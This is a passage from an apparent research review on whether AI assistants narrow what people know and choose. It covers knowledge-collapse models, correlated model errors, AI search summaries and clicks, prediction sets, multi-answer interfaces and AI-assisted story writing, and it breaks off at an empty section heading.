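The AI reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average over a simulation, compared with communities that had no AI. Whether this did harm depended on the problem. When the ten decisions could be made largely separately from the other ten, the community often ended up with better strategies, especially if it used the AI moderately. When the two sets of decisions strongly affected each other, the AI helped little at best and did harm when scientists used it often. The best scientist's method did not suit colleagues who had made different choices elsewhere, and asking for advice took time away from exploring.

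The AI brought early gains in every kind of community. Scientists who could explore only five decisions on their own kept a small benefit, but where scientists could explore 15, the gains often turned into losses. A trial that measured only the first months of AI use could therefore miss the harm.

Randomizing the advice among the top tenth of scientists helped only where the problem could be split up, while personalizing it helped much more widely. But the model's assumptions favor personalized advice, because the AI has perfect information about each scientist's strategy and can predict exactly what a change would achieve. They also favor AI in general, because the scientists can tell at once whether a suggestion is an improvement and reject it if it isn't, which real researchers often can't do.

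One objection to worries about monoculture is that people should converge when the answer is right, and the simulation supports it. Variety fell more in problems that could be split up than in others, but the AI often improved results in those same problems. A loss of variety is therefore not harmful in itself, but it does harm when it happens before people have tested the alternatives well enough.

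### Knowledge collapse

Researchers have used two models to study whether cheap AI answers could reduce what a society knows. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes a community whose members can draw on the full range of human knowledge or use a cheaper AI that mostly returns common views. With the model's default settings, a 20% discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they would be without one.

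People see fewer rare ideas when they rely on an AI that returns only common ones. Suppose ideas follow a bell curve, with about 32% of them more than one standard deviation from the average. If people get half their ideas from an AI that returns only those within one standard deviation, the rarer ones make up only about 16% of what they see. The average doesn't change, so nothing they learn is obviously wrong. The Decoder reports a similar example from Peterson, in which a person asks what causes inflation and an assistant answers "monetary policy". The answer isn't made up, but the person may never hear of other explanations.

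The figure of 2.3 depends on the chosen settings, so it is not a forecast. The model also assumes that AI returns a narrow range of ideas, which fits how assistants usually respond, but many can give less common answers when asked. Peterson also lets people notice that rare ideas are valuable and make an effort to find them, so whether knowledge collapses depends partly on whether enough people notice.

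*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, describes a different way AI could reduce collective knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. When people work something out for themselves, they learn about their own situation and also add a little to the general knowledge. For example, a farmer who tests a fertilizer learns what suits one field, and neighbors learn something about the local soil. If an AI tells each farmer what to use, fewer will run tests. Each farmer saves effort, but the neighbors lose information they were getting for free. The Stone Center's summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), describes the result as better decisions today and a threat to what the community knows in the long run.

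Through this mechanism, an assistant would discourage testing even if it gave every farmer different and excellent advice. Showing several answers would therefore help only if it led people to investigate for themselves, and a convenient list of options might not. Neither model comes with a test of its predictions on data about real communities.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

People who use different assistants form a polyculture only if the underlying models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined this with multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models each answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

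Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but they may therefore have a larger proportion of those errors in common. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a similar pattern from October 2026. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

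Models trained on the same data can make the same errors, however many models there are. Cohen and colleagues consider a small group missing from a dataset. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 people will include none of its members about 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may then fail on all of them. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%. Training more models on the same data helps only when the errors come from randomness in training.

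Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier studies set this baseline too low because they ignored the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two independent models are each right 70% of the time. If all questions are equally hard, both will be right or both wrong on 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). But if the models are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, the figure rises to 66%, even though neither model has influenced the other and they have no special flaw in common.

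When Jo and colleagues adjusted the data that Kim's group had used for question difficulty and for especially tempting wrong answers, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they also showed that this adjustment can hide real monoculture. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that all the models get wrong because they share a flaw looks like a hard question. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, there seemed to be almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared when they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

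The choice of baseline matters less for a group that relies on the answers. Suppose the eleven advisers are each right 90% of the time on 60% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, and their errors on any given question are independent. But the majority is usually wrong on the hard questions, so its overall accuracy is also about 70%. By Jo's measure, these advisers show no monoculture, yet the group gains nothing from having eleven of them instead of one. It would get more right answers from a single shared adviser who is right 80% of the time.

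People share errors too. Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. So the independent human evaluators in the hiring model are an idealization, as are the eleven independent advisers. Neither Kim's study nor Jo's compares assistants with the colleagues, books and websites that people would otherwise consult, so neither can show whether assistants make shared errors more common.

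## What a single direct answer gains and loses

Whether assistants narrow what people learn depends on what people would otherwise consult, which for many questions is a search engine. A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of links, about ten to a page, and the person decides which to open.

Search engines answered some queries directly long before ChatGPT. *Direct Answers for Search Queries in the Long Tail* (Bernstein, Teevan and colleagues, 2012) describes results pages that answered queries about the weather, definitions and movies without a click. Developers had to create each type of answer by hand, so these answers covered only popular needs. Language models removed that limit. In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that usually appear above the links. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages the search system retrieves, and each summary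 links to sources, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and that the typical summary was 67 words long. Google's AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation.

The composed answers cite fewer sources than a results page lists. For *Answer Bubbles* (2026), Huang, Goyal and colleagues sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems. Google's ordinary results gave nine or ten links per query. AI Overviews, when they appeared, cited seven sources on average, and GPT-4o mini with web search cited a median of three.

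### The dilemma of the direct answer

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) traces how search engines first listed sources, then recommended a single source, and finally extracted an answer from it. People seem to prefer direct answers, but the paper argues that these have greater drawbacks than one might expect. *Conversational Search* (Anand, Cavedon and colleagues, 2020), a report on a research seminar, notes that a direct answer is quick and convenient but may be wrong, and that it reduces the range of possibilities a person considers. A voice assistant that reads out one answer gives no sign that there are others.

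People see the benefit of a single direct answer immediately, but they may never notice what it leaves out. A gardener who asks why tomato leaves are turning yellow might hear "too little nitrogen" and buy fertilizer. On a page of search results, the second title might have mentioned overwatering. Without seeing that title, the gardener has no reason to suspect another cause.

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes how fast, fluent answers from AI may lead people to skip checking whether information is accurate or misleading. It tests an assistant that avoids direct answers and instead suggests ways to check a claim. This approach protects people's judgment but gives up the convenience that drew them to an assistant.

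### The case for one answer

A single direct answer saves reading time. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected web pages with a median length of about 2,100 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. At 240 words a minute, one such page takes almost seven minutes to read and ten take over an hour, while a 67-word summary takes about 17 seconds.

Many people would also struggle to choose between several answers. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies in which people often overrated their ability to find and judge information. It also cites research in which people answered fewer than half of medical search questions correctly and other work in which searching made people more confident.

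Suppose an assistant's best answer is right 80% of the time, and when it offers two answers, the right one is among them 90% of the time. Someone who picks between the two by tossing a coin will be right only 45% of the time. To do better than the single answer, a user would have to pick correctly in more than eight out of nine cases where the pair includes the right answer. The assistant could reduce the risk of a wrong choice by saying which answer it prefers, since people who can't judge could follow its preference. The risk also largely disappears when both answers are valid, as with two proofs of the same theorem.

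A single recommendation also makes it clearer who is responsible. A doctor who recommends one treatment has to defend that choice, while a doctor who lists five leaves the decision, and perhaps the blame, to the patient. A company whose assistant lists five possibilities can likewise point out that the right one was there. But people also need to know how certain a recommendation is, and answers based on web search express less doubt. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers from memory, 1.5% of its answers with web search and 1.0% of AI Overviews. Words expressing certainty also fell, from 1.0% in answers from memory to 0.7% with web search and 0.5% in AI Overviews, which weakens their conclusion that confident language survived while hedging declined.

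A single answer can also hide a disagreement that people would want to know about. Huang and colleagues cite an audit by Hu and colleagues of Google searches about baby care and pregnancy. It compared AI Overviews with featured snippets, passages Google takes from a web page and displays as an answer. The two disagreed on 33% of queries. When they disagree, a parent who sees both at least knows to check further.

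When a question has one right answer, as in Kirsten and colleagues' example of who worked out the double-helix structure of DNA, alternatives would only waste the reader's time or create needless doubt. The case for a single answer is strong when the answer is settled, or when a wrong choice would have serious consequences and the person can't judge the options. It is much weaker when several answers are valid and the person wants to learn.

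### The variety of claims in models and on the web

Wright and colleagues compared the variety of factual claims in models' answers with the variety on the web. They asked 27 models for information on 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and public figures from 12 countries, and worded the request 200 different ways for each topic. A language model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims that meant the same thing. They used the top 40 Google results for each topic to represent the web.

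They measured variety by Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to count species. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*, the formula is

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

*D* works like the effective number of answers but gives more weight to rare claims. If one claim makes up 90% of the total and ten others make up 1% each, *D* is 1.7, while the effective number of answers is 1.2.

Search results had an average diversity score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 scored by the best model, GPT-5. The real gap is probably larger. Bigger samples reveal more rare claims, so the researchers trimmed the samples to make them equally complete. But the web samples were often less complete than the models' samples even before trimming, which lowered the score for search.

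Newer models, though, generally produced more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Parikh found that later releases often chose more conventional single words, but both findings can hold, since a model can include more facts in an essay and still favor "serendipity" when asked for a word. Giving models web pages to draw on also raised their average score, from about 940 to about 1,600. The increase was greater for topics from countries where the search results were more varied, and the researchers had searched from the United States. For five of the eight countries examined, the models' claims also reflected the English Wikipedia more than the one in the local language.

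Few people read 40 pages about a topic, and nobody sends an assistant 200 versions of the same request. The study therefore measures the variety a large population could find. Someone who reads one web page might encounter no more variety than someone who reads one reply. The study also counts claims without checking whether they are true, so errors on web pages or in replies add to the scores.

### Whether conversation narrows the search

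Assistants may also affect what people look for. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 115 Americans researched a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Some used a basic search engine and others a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to sources. For each question, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, which were fairly evenly divided between the two sides.

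For each person, the researchers took the percentage of queries that favored the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that showed links. People made three or four queries each, so the chatbot's effect amounts to about half a query per person. The cause may be that people tend to type keywords into a search box but ask a chatbot full questions, which more often reveal an opinion.

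The systems made no significant difference to people's attitudes or to how one-sided their essays were. Afterwards, everyone read two new articles, one on each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Chatbot users agreed more with the article that matched their view, by 1.8 to 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 points for search users. Each group had only about 40 people, and the search engine was much simpler than Google, so this is weak evidence about the products people use now.

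A later series of 21 studies with almost 10,000 participants shows that search engines have a similar problem. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people's search terms tended to lean toward what they already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24 across six topics). The researchers then randomly assigned people to one-sided searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Some people ran the searches on Google, and people in a separate study read ChatGPT's replies to the same phrases. Afterwards, the beliefs of people assigned to opposite phrases differed by this many standard deviations:

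| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| **Gas prices** | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| **Crime rates** | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| **Nuclear energy** | 1.39 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT's replies influenced people even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. But ChatGPT's effects were not consistently more one-sided than Google's. The studies used GPT-3.5, an old model, and did not randomly assign people to ChatGPT or Google, so small differences in the table mean little. Leung and Urminsky also found that broader results made people more willing to update their beliefs, whether they used a search engine or a chatbot.

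### What people open when the page contains an answer

Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to those without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%), although Pew counted leaving the browser for five seconds or more as ending a session.

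Summaries appear more often for long queries and questions, which might lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the differences in clicks remained after adjusting for query type and individual habits, but cautions that this doesn't establish cause.

In a randomized experiment for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension secretly removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. About 42% of searches would normally have shown an overview. In those searches, people who saw the overviews made 0.38 visits to outside websites per search, about 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose overviews were hidden.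 The share of searches that led to no outside visit was 72% with overviews and 54% without. The effect occurred only when the overview was at the top of the page. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in visits at 39.8%.

Removing the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with Google or how easily they felt they found information. This weakens the argument that direct answers are more convenient, at least for summaries on a results page, though a survey after two weeks might not detect a few seconds saved on each search. A third group, who had to use AI Mode, visited even fewer websites and were less satisfied, but so many of them dropped out or got around the change that the comparison is unreliable.

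None of this shows what people believed. Someone who leaves after reading a summary may have accepted it, distrusted it or found that it confirmed what they already knew, and someone who opens a website may read only its first line. But visits matter to the websites. Agarwal and Sen warn that sites that lose visitors may publish good material less often, which would leave future summaries with less to draw on, though they did not test this.

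### Whether search was already narrow

One objection to these worries is that most people only ever read the top results, and the experiment largely supports this. Even without overviews, more than half of the searches that would have shown one led to no outside website, and the visits that overviews replaced were mostly to the first three results. Pew Research Center found that the same three sites, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit, were the most common sources in both formats, with 15% of the links in AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results. Someone who reads a summary of seven sources instead of the top result may learn about more possibilities.

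But a results page also shows people the titles of pages they don't open. The gardener could learn about overwatering from a title alone. *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024) accepts that people favor the top results, but argues that they need the other links to judge where information comes from. AI Overviews keep the list of links further down, while a chatbot's reply may contain no list.

The objection also doesn't account for differences between people. Suppose 1,000 people make the same search and each opens one of ten results. If 40% choose the first, 20% the second, 10% the third and the rest are spread evenly over the other seven, the effective number of pages they read is about 4.5. If they all read the same summary instead, that number falls to 1. These shares are invented, and the loss would be smaller if the pages mostly repeated each other or the summary covered their main points.

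People who use different assistants may still get answers drawn from different sources. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 websites that each system cited most and found that GPT-4o mini's list overlapped with that of AI Overviews by only 24%. GPT-4o mini relied more on encyclopedias and news sites. Only 0.1% of its citations were to social media and forums, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews and 13.4% for ordinary Google results. A remedy discussed only on forums would therefore be more likely to reach someone who reads through Google's links than someone who asks GPT-4o mini.

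## How several answers affect a person's own judgement

Someone who asks two assistants the same question, or asks one assistant twice, may get contradictory answers. This could make the person think harder or simply confuse them. Nearly all experiments on this use questions with a single right answer so that researchers can score people's decisions. The results therefore apply more to catching an AI's mistakes than to choosing between valid answers, such as two proofs of a theorem.

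### Passages that contradict each other

Before an early experiment reported in *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies to see how they varied. Some pairs differed in their main answer and others only in the details, but the most common difference was in wording alone.

The researchers then had 252 people read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Correct passages named the United Kingdom and incorrect ones named Germany. Passages that named the same country differed only in wording, and the researchers tried every combination of correct and incorrect passages. Readers answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

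Readers who saw contradictory passages thought the AI was less capable, but their comprehension scores were about the same as everyone else's. Their scores were higher only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the share of passages that were correct, and only for people who read two passages rather than three. Scores also rose with the share of correct passages, so they partly measured whether readers came away with correct information, as well as whether they understood the text.

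The readers' changes of mind are easier to interpret. Before reading anything, each person guessed the country. The table shows how many of those whose guess differed from the passages, or from most of them, switched:

| | All passages agreed | Three passages split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| **First guess right, majority wrong** | 18 of 19 switched | 11 of 16 switched |
| **First guess wrong, majority right** | 36 of 38 switched | 27 of 38 switched |

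A dissenting passage helped some people keep a right answer but helped others keep a wrong one. The numbers are small and come from a single question.

### Panels of three and five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested the effect of having several advisers on 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They made each prediction on their own first, then read the advice and could change their prediction. The main comparison used the 260 people who received advice from one, three or five AI advisers.

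The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make predictions by working through a series of questions about a case. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), but the trees made different mistakes.

People's first predictions were right 64% of the time on average. On the income task, accuracy after the advice was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was about 64% with one adviser and about 68% with three. The number of advisers did not significantly affect accuracy on the reoffending task. Five advisers gave no significant gain over one on any task, although the gain on the dating task was close to significant.

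These gains are modest. If the advisers' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their majorities were probably less accurate than that. Even so, people with three advisers on the dating task did slightly worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying a single adviser every time.

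### What people do when the advisers agree

Overreliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgment was right. To measure it, Tsuchiya and Baba looked at cases in which a person's first prediction differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel:

| | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | | Corrected a wrong answer when the majority was right | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
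| | **Unanimous panel** | **Split panel** | **Unanimous panel** | **Split panel** |
| **Income** | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| **Reoffending** | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| **Dating** | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

On the income task, people who were right at first gave up their answer 79% of the time when all three advisers were wrong. A single dissenting adviser reduced this to 40%. But dissent also made people less willing to accept good advice, as it did in the Nobel experiment. When people on the income task disagreed with the majority at first, their final answers were right 57% of the time with unanimous panels and 51% with split ones.

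The researchers did not choose when the advisers would agree. Unanimous panels were right more often than split ones, so people had good reason to take unanimity seriously. Following a unanimous panel usually helped them, but it hurt them in the minority of cases where the whole panel was wrong.

When four of five advisers agreed and one dissented, people's accuracy improved after the advice on all three tasks. Accuracy did not improve on any task when the panel split three to two. Confidence, which people rated from 0 to 6, fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on the income task and from 3.54 to 3.13 on the reoffending task. A three-to-two split is weak evidence, so people should be less sure after seeing it, and the fall in confidence isn't necessarily bad. But they had to read five explanations to learn that the advisers were split, and their predictions were no better.

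Participants' comments suggest two reasons for following a majority. Some people treated the advice as a vote and thought the larger side was more likely to be right. Others felt they had to go along with the majority. In a further experiment with 88 people, giving the three advisers human names, photographs and a conversational tone changed neither participants' accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice.

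Whether dissent helps should depend on how good the original advice is. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which people saw a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. Some kinds of second opinion helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. But the results suggest that always showing other people's opinions is more likely to lower people's accuracy when the AI is accurate, and to raise it when the AI is often wrong.

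### Lists that show how uncertain a model is

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a program builds to contain the right answer with a stated probability, such as 90%. The list is short when the model's uncertainty is low and long when it is high, whereas a panel has the same number of advisers however hard the question is.

The usual method is conformal prediction. Suppose a model gives a probability to each possible label for a photograph. Developers take 99 photographs whose correct labels they know and score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. They use the 90th lowest score as a cutoff. For a new photograph, the list includes every label whose score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cutoff.

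If the cutoff is 0.8, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a photograph probabilities of 45% for "cup", 35% for "bowl" and 12% for "vase", the list is "cup, bowl". If it gives "cup" 95%, the list contains only "cup".

The method works because the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, provided that the photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. It therefore falls at or below the cutoff 90% of the time. More generally, with *n* known examples and a permitted error rate *α*, the cutoff is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and

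P(the list contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − *α*

This guarantee holds on average over all photographs, so lists for one kind of object may miss the correct label more often. It also requires examples similar to the questions people will ask, and these are hard to collect for an assistant that answers questions about anything.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists on 450 people. The tasks were to identify an object photographed from an odd angle and shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in a Reddit comment, and say what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. People had either no help, a list that always had three labels, or a list that varied in length. Both kinds of list were about equally likely to contain the right answer.

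People were more accurate with lists of varying length than with lists of fixed length on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with varying lists and 55.4% with fixed ones. Varying lists helped most when they contained just one label, so much of the benefit came from giving a single answer when the model's confidence was high, rather than from the alternatives. With a version of the method that gave slightly longer lists, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 56.9%.

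Neither kind of list saved time consistently. On the emotion task, people without help finished fastest. On two of the three tasks, people with lists would have been right more often if they had always accepted the model's first choice. The emotion task was one of these, and the model's first choice there was right 67.2% of the time.

People can also go wrong by rejecting a list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort images into 16 categories. Those who had to choose from a model's list of suggested labels were more accurate than those who could pick a label outside it. Without help, people were right 76% of the time and the model 84.8%, so on average they had reason to trust the model over themselves.

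A person who has to choose from a list of answers will be wrong if the list omits the right one, even if they would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to limit how often this happens, but found that it can also reduce the gain in average accuracy. An ordinary assistant can't force its users to choose from its suggestions, so they can still give an answer it omitted, but they lose some of the accuracy gained from restricting the choice.

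Very long lists can be harder to use than no list at all. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports an experiment in which about 600 people labeled images with no suggestions, the model's top suggestion, its top ten or a prediction set. For easy images, prediction sets gave no advantage. For hard images that the researchers had distorted, so that they were unlike the model's training data, the share of correct labels was:

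| Average length of the prediction set | No suggestions | Top suggestion | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30 labels** | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| **91 labels** | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The two rows concern different images. In the first, the list roughly doubled people's accuracy. In the second, the model was so unsure that the list didn't help, and the other two displays made people less accurate. People also overlooked correct labels they were shown. When they mislabeled undistorted images, the correct label was among the options displayed 60% of the time for people with prediction sets and 80% of the time for people with the top ten.

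A list without probabilities also leaves people unsure how to use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way to act on a prediction set. For example, a patient given the list "harmless mole, melanoma" can't tell whether the chance of melanoma is 2% or 45%. A doctor might recommend waiting in the first case and removing the mole in the second. People face the same difficulty when an assistant offers several explanations without saying how likely each one is.

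### Interfaces that show many replies

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, either one GPT-4 answer or ten answers to the same question. One version of the ten-answer display used colors to mark similar sentences. The number of answers did not significantly affect how much people trusted the model, how human it seemed or how demanding they found the task. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

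In the interviews, several people who had seen the model contradict itself on a logic puzzle concluded that it was bad at logic. On a factual question about planets, the model gave the same main answer every time, and one person said that in such a case "I wouldn't even check Google".

The logic puzzle shows why that is risky. The task is to work out which of three women has an elder brother, and one of them, Keira, is the oldest in her family. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce a set of ten answers, eight of which begin with the claim that Keira has an elder brother. A reader who chose the most common answer would be wrong, though one who noticed the contradictions would learn that the model was unreliable.

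The four participants who asked for advice about work-life balance, a question with several valid answers, were more open to differences between the replies. One liked having more replies because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". This could mean that the person found advice that suited their circumstances or that they chose advice that matched what they already believed, and an assistant that offers five views makes both easier.

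A person can read ten replies, but patterns across dozens are hard to see. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that draws many replies as paths through a single diagram. Shared words appear once, and the paths branch where the replies differ. If a model repeatedly names Zeus when asked for a Greek god, the diagram makes obvious a repetition that someone who asks once can't see.

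In three experiments with 40 to 47 people each, Reif and colleagues compared the diagram with a plain list. People were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram at judging which of two sets of replies was more varied. With the list, they were about 6 points more accurate at answering questions about the content of one set and 10 points more accurate at identifying specific differences between two sets. The diagram worked best for short replies with a similar structure and was unreadable for varied stories. The tasks tested how well people understood a model's behavior, which is useful for designing prompts, but not whether people made better decisions.

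Other interfaces compare different models. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMartini*, surveyed 383 mostly young people, 93% of whom said they used two or more models. They then gave 19 people access for a week to a website with four models. Participants said one or two models were enough to check a fact, but they wanted more for creative work. They especially valued replies that contained something unexpected.

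LLMartini, the system that Shi and colleagues built from these findings, shows replies side by side when they differ greatly and merges them when they overlap. In a test with 18 people, it was faster and less demanding than switching between browser tabs and combining replies by hand. But the test doesn't show whether several models lead to better answers than one, because people consulted several models in both conditions and the researchers measured speed, effort and satisfaction rather than the quality of the results.

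### When agreement is misleading

LLMartini highlights text that only one model produced. Where several models' answers agree, it leaves the text unmarked to indicate that it is reliable. Such text is less reliable if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on 34% of questions and all wrong on 3%, so a unanimous answer will be right about 93% of the time. Now suppose that on half the questions they always give the same answer because they learned it from the same sources, while their errors on the other half are independent. A unanimous answer will then be right only 76% of the time. A user who sees three matching replies can't tell which case applies. Kim and colleagues found that models that are wrong often choose the same wrong answer, so the second case is closer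 to reality.

Ten replies from one model are even weaker evidence, because an error the model learned in training can appear in all ten. Comparing them can reveal that the model is guessing, but their agreement doesn't show that it is right.

False reassurance is probably a more serious problem than confusion or reading time. At 240 words a minute, three 180-word passages take a little over two minutes to read, compared with 45 seconds for one, which is tedious for a trivial question but acceptable for an important one. A reader confused by conflicting answers at least knows there is something to check, while one who has read three matching wrong answers has no such warning and may feel they have already checked.

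## Whether several answers keep people different from one another

Showing alternatives may help each person choose without keeping a population varied, because everyone may see the same alternatives. Suppose a question has ten valid answers and a million people ask it. Three assistants would have these effects:

| What the assistant shows | What people end up with | Effective number of answers |
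|---|---|---|
| **The same answer to almost everyone** | 90% have one answer, and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine | 1.2 |
| **The same five answers to everyone** | 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% choose each of the five | 3.1 |
| **One of the ten, drawn at random for each user** | 10% have each answer | 10 |

For the menu of five, the squared shares add up to 0.325 (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05²), so the effective number of answers is 1/0.325, or about 3.1. The menu preserves more variety than the single answer by this measure, but five of the ten answers now reach nobody. With the first assistant, about 11,000 people still have each of the nine rarer answers, which is enough for someone to try them and tell others. The effective number barely reflects this loss because it gives such small groups almost no weight. A fixed menu can therefore lead to a monoculture too. Random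 single answers keep the population most varied but leave each user unaware of the other nine.

How much a menu narrows people's choices also depends on why they choose as they do. If half take whatever is listed first, a fifth take whatever is second, and so on, shuffling the order for each user would raise the effective number from 3.1 to 5. Showing each user a different random five of the ten would raise it to 10. But if everyone has the same tastes, they will all pick the same favorite from a fixed menu, whatever its order. Different random menus would then raise the effective number only from 1 to 2.9, because half of the users would see the overall favorite and pick it.

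Researchers found the same problem in systems that recommend products or movies. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) reports simulations in which every system that did not recommend at random made users more alike, sometimes without becoming more useful to them. In the simulations for *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), recommendations based on what people had already consumed steered them toward the same blockbusters, which made them more alike but hardly changed the variety within each person's choices.

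### One story idea or five

In an early experiment with GPT-4, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) compared one AI suggestion with several. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had AI help rated them for novelty. Compared with stories written alone, scores were 5.4% higher when writers had access to one idea and 8.1% higher when they had access to up to five.

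The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to compare each story with the average of all the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the similarity score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. They report these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%, but those percentages are shares of the 8.1-point range between the highest and lowest scores among people who wrote alone. Relative to the average score of about 90, both increases are around 1%. The standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points among the solo stories, so each increase is roughly half a standard deviation. De Rooij and Biskjaer later found a somewhat smaller average increase across many studies, a third of a standard deviation.

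The experiment doesn't establish that offering five ideas instead of one preserves variety. Stories in the five-idea group were 0.15 points less similar to one another, but this difference has a standard error of about 0.24, calculated from the published standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. Compared with one idea, five could have made the stories anywhere from 0.6 points less similar to 0.3 points more similar.

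The experiment was also a weak test of offering alternatives. Writers who could request up to five ideas requested 2.55 on average, and only a quarter took all five. Each click sent GPT-4 the same prompt, so additional ideas came from the same narrow range as the first. Compared with stories written without AI, stories by writers with access to five ideas were 4.1 points closer to an AI idea, usually the first one the writer saw. For writers with access to one idea, the difference was 4.3 points.

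### More varied ideas

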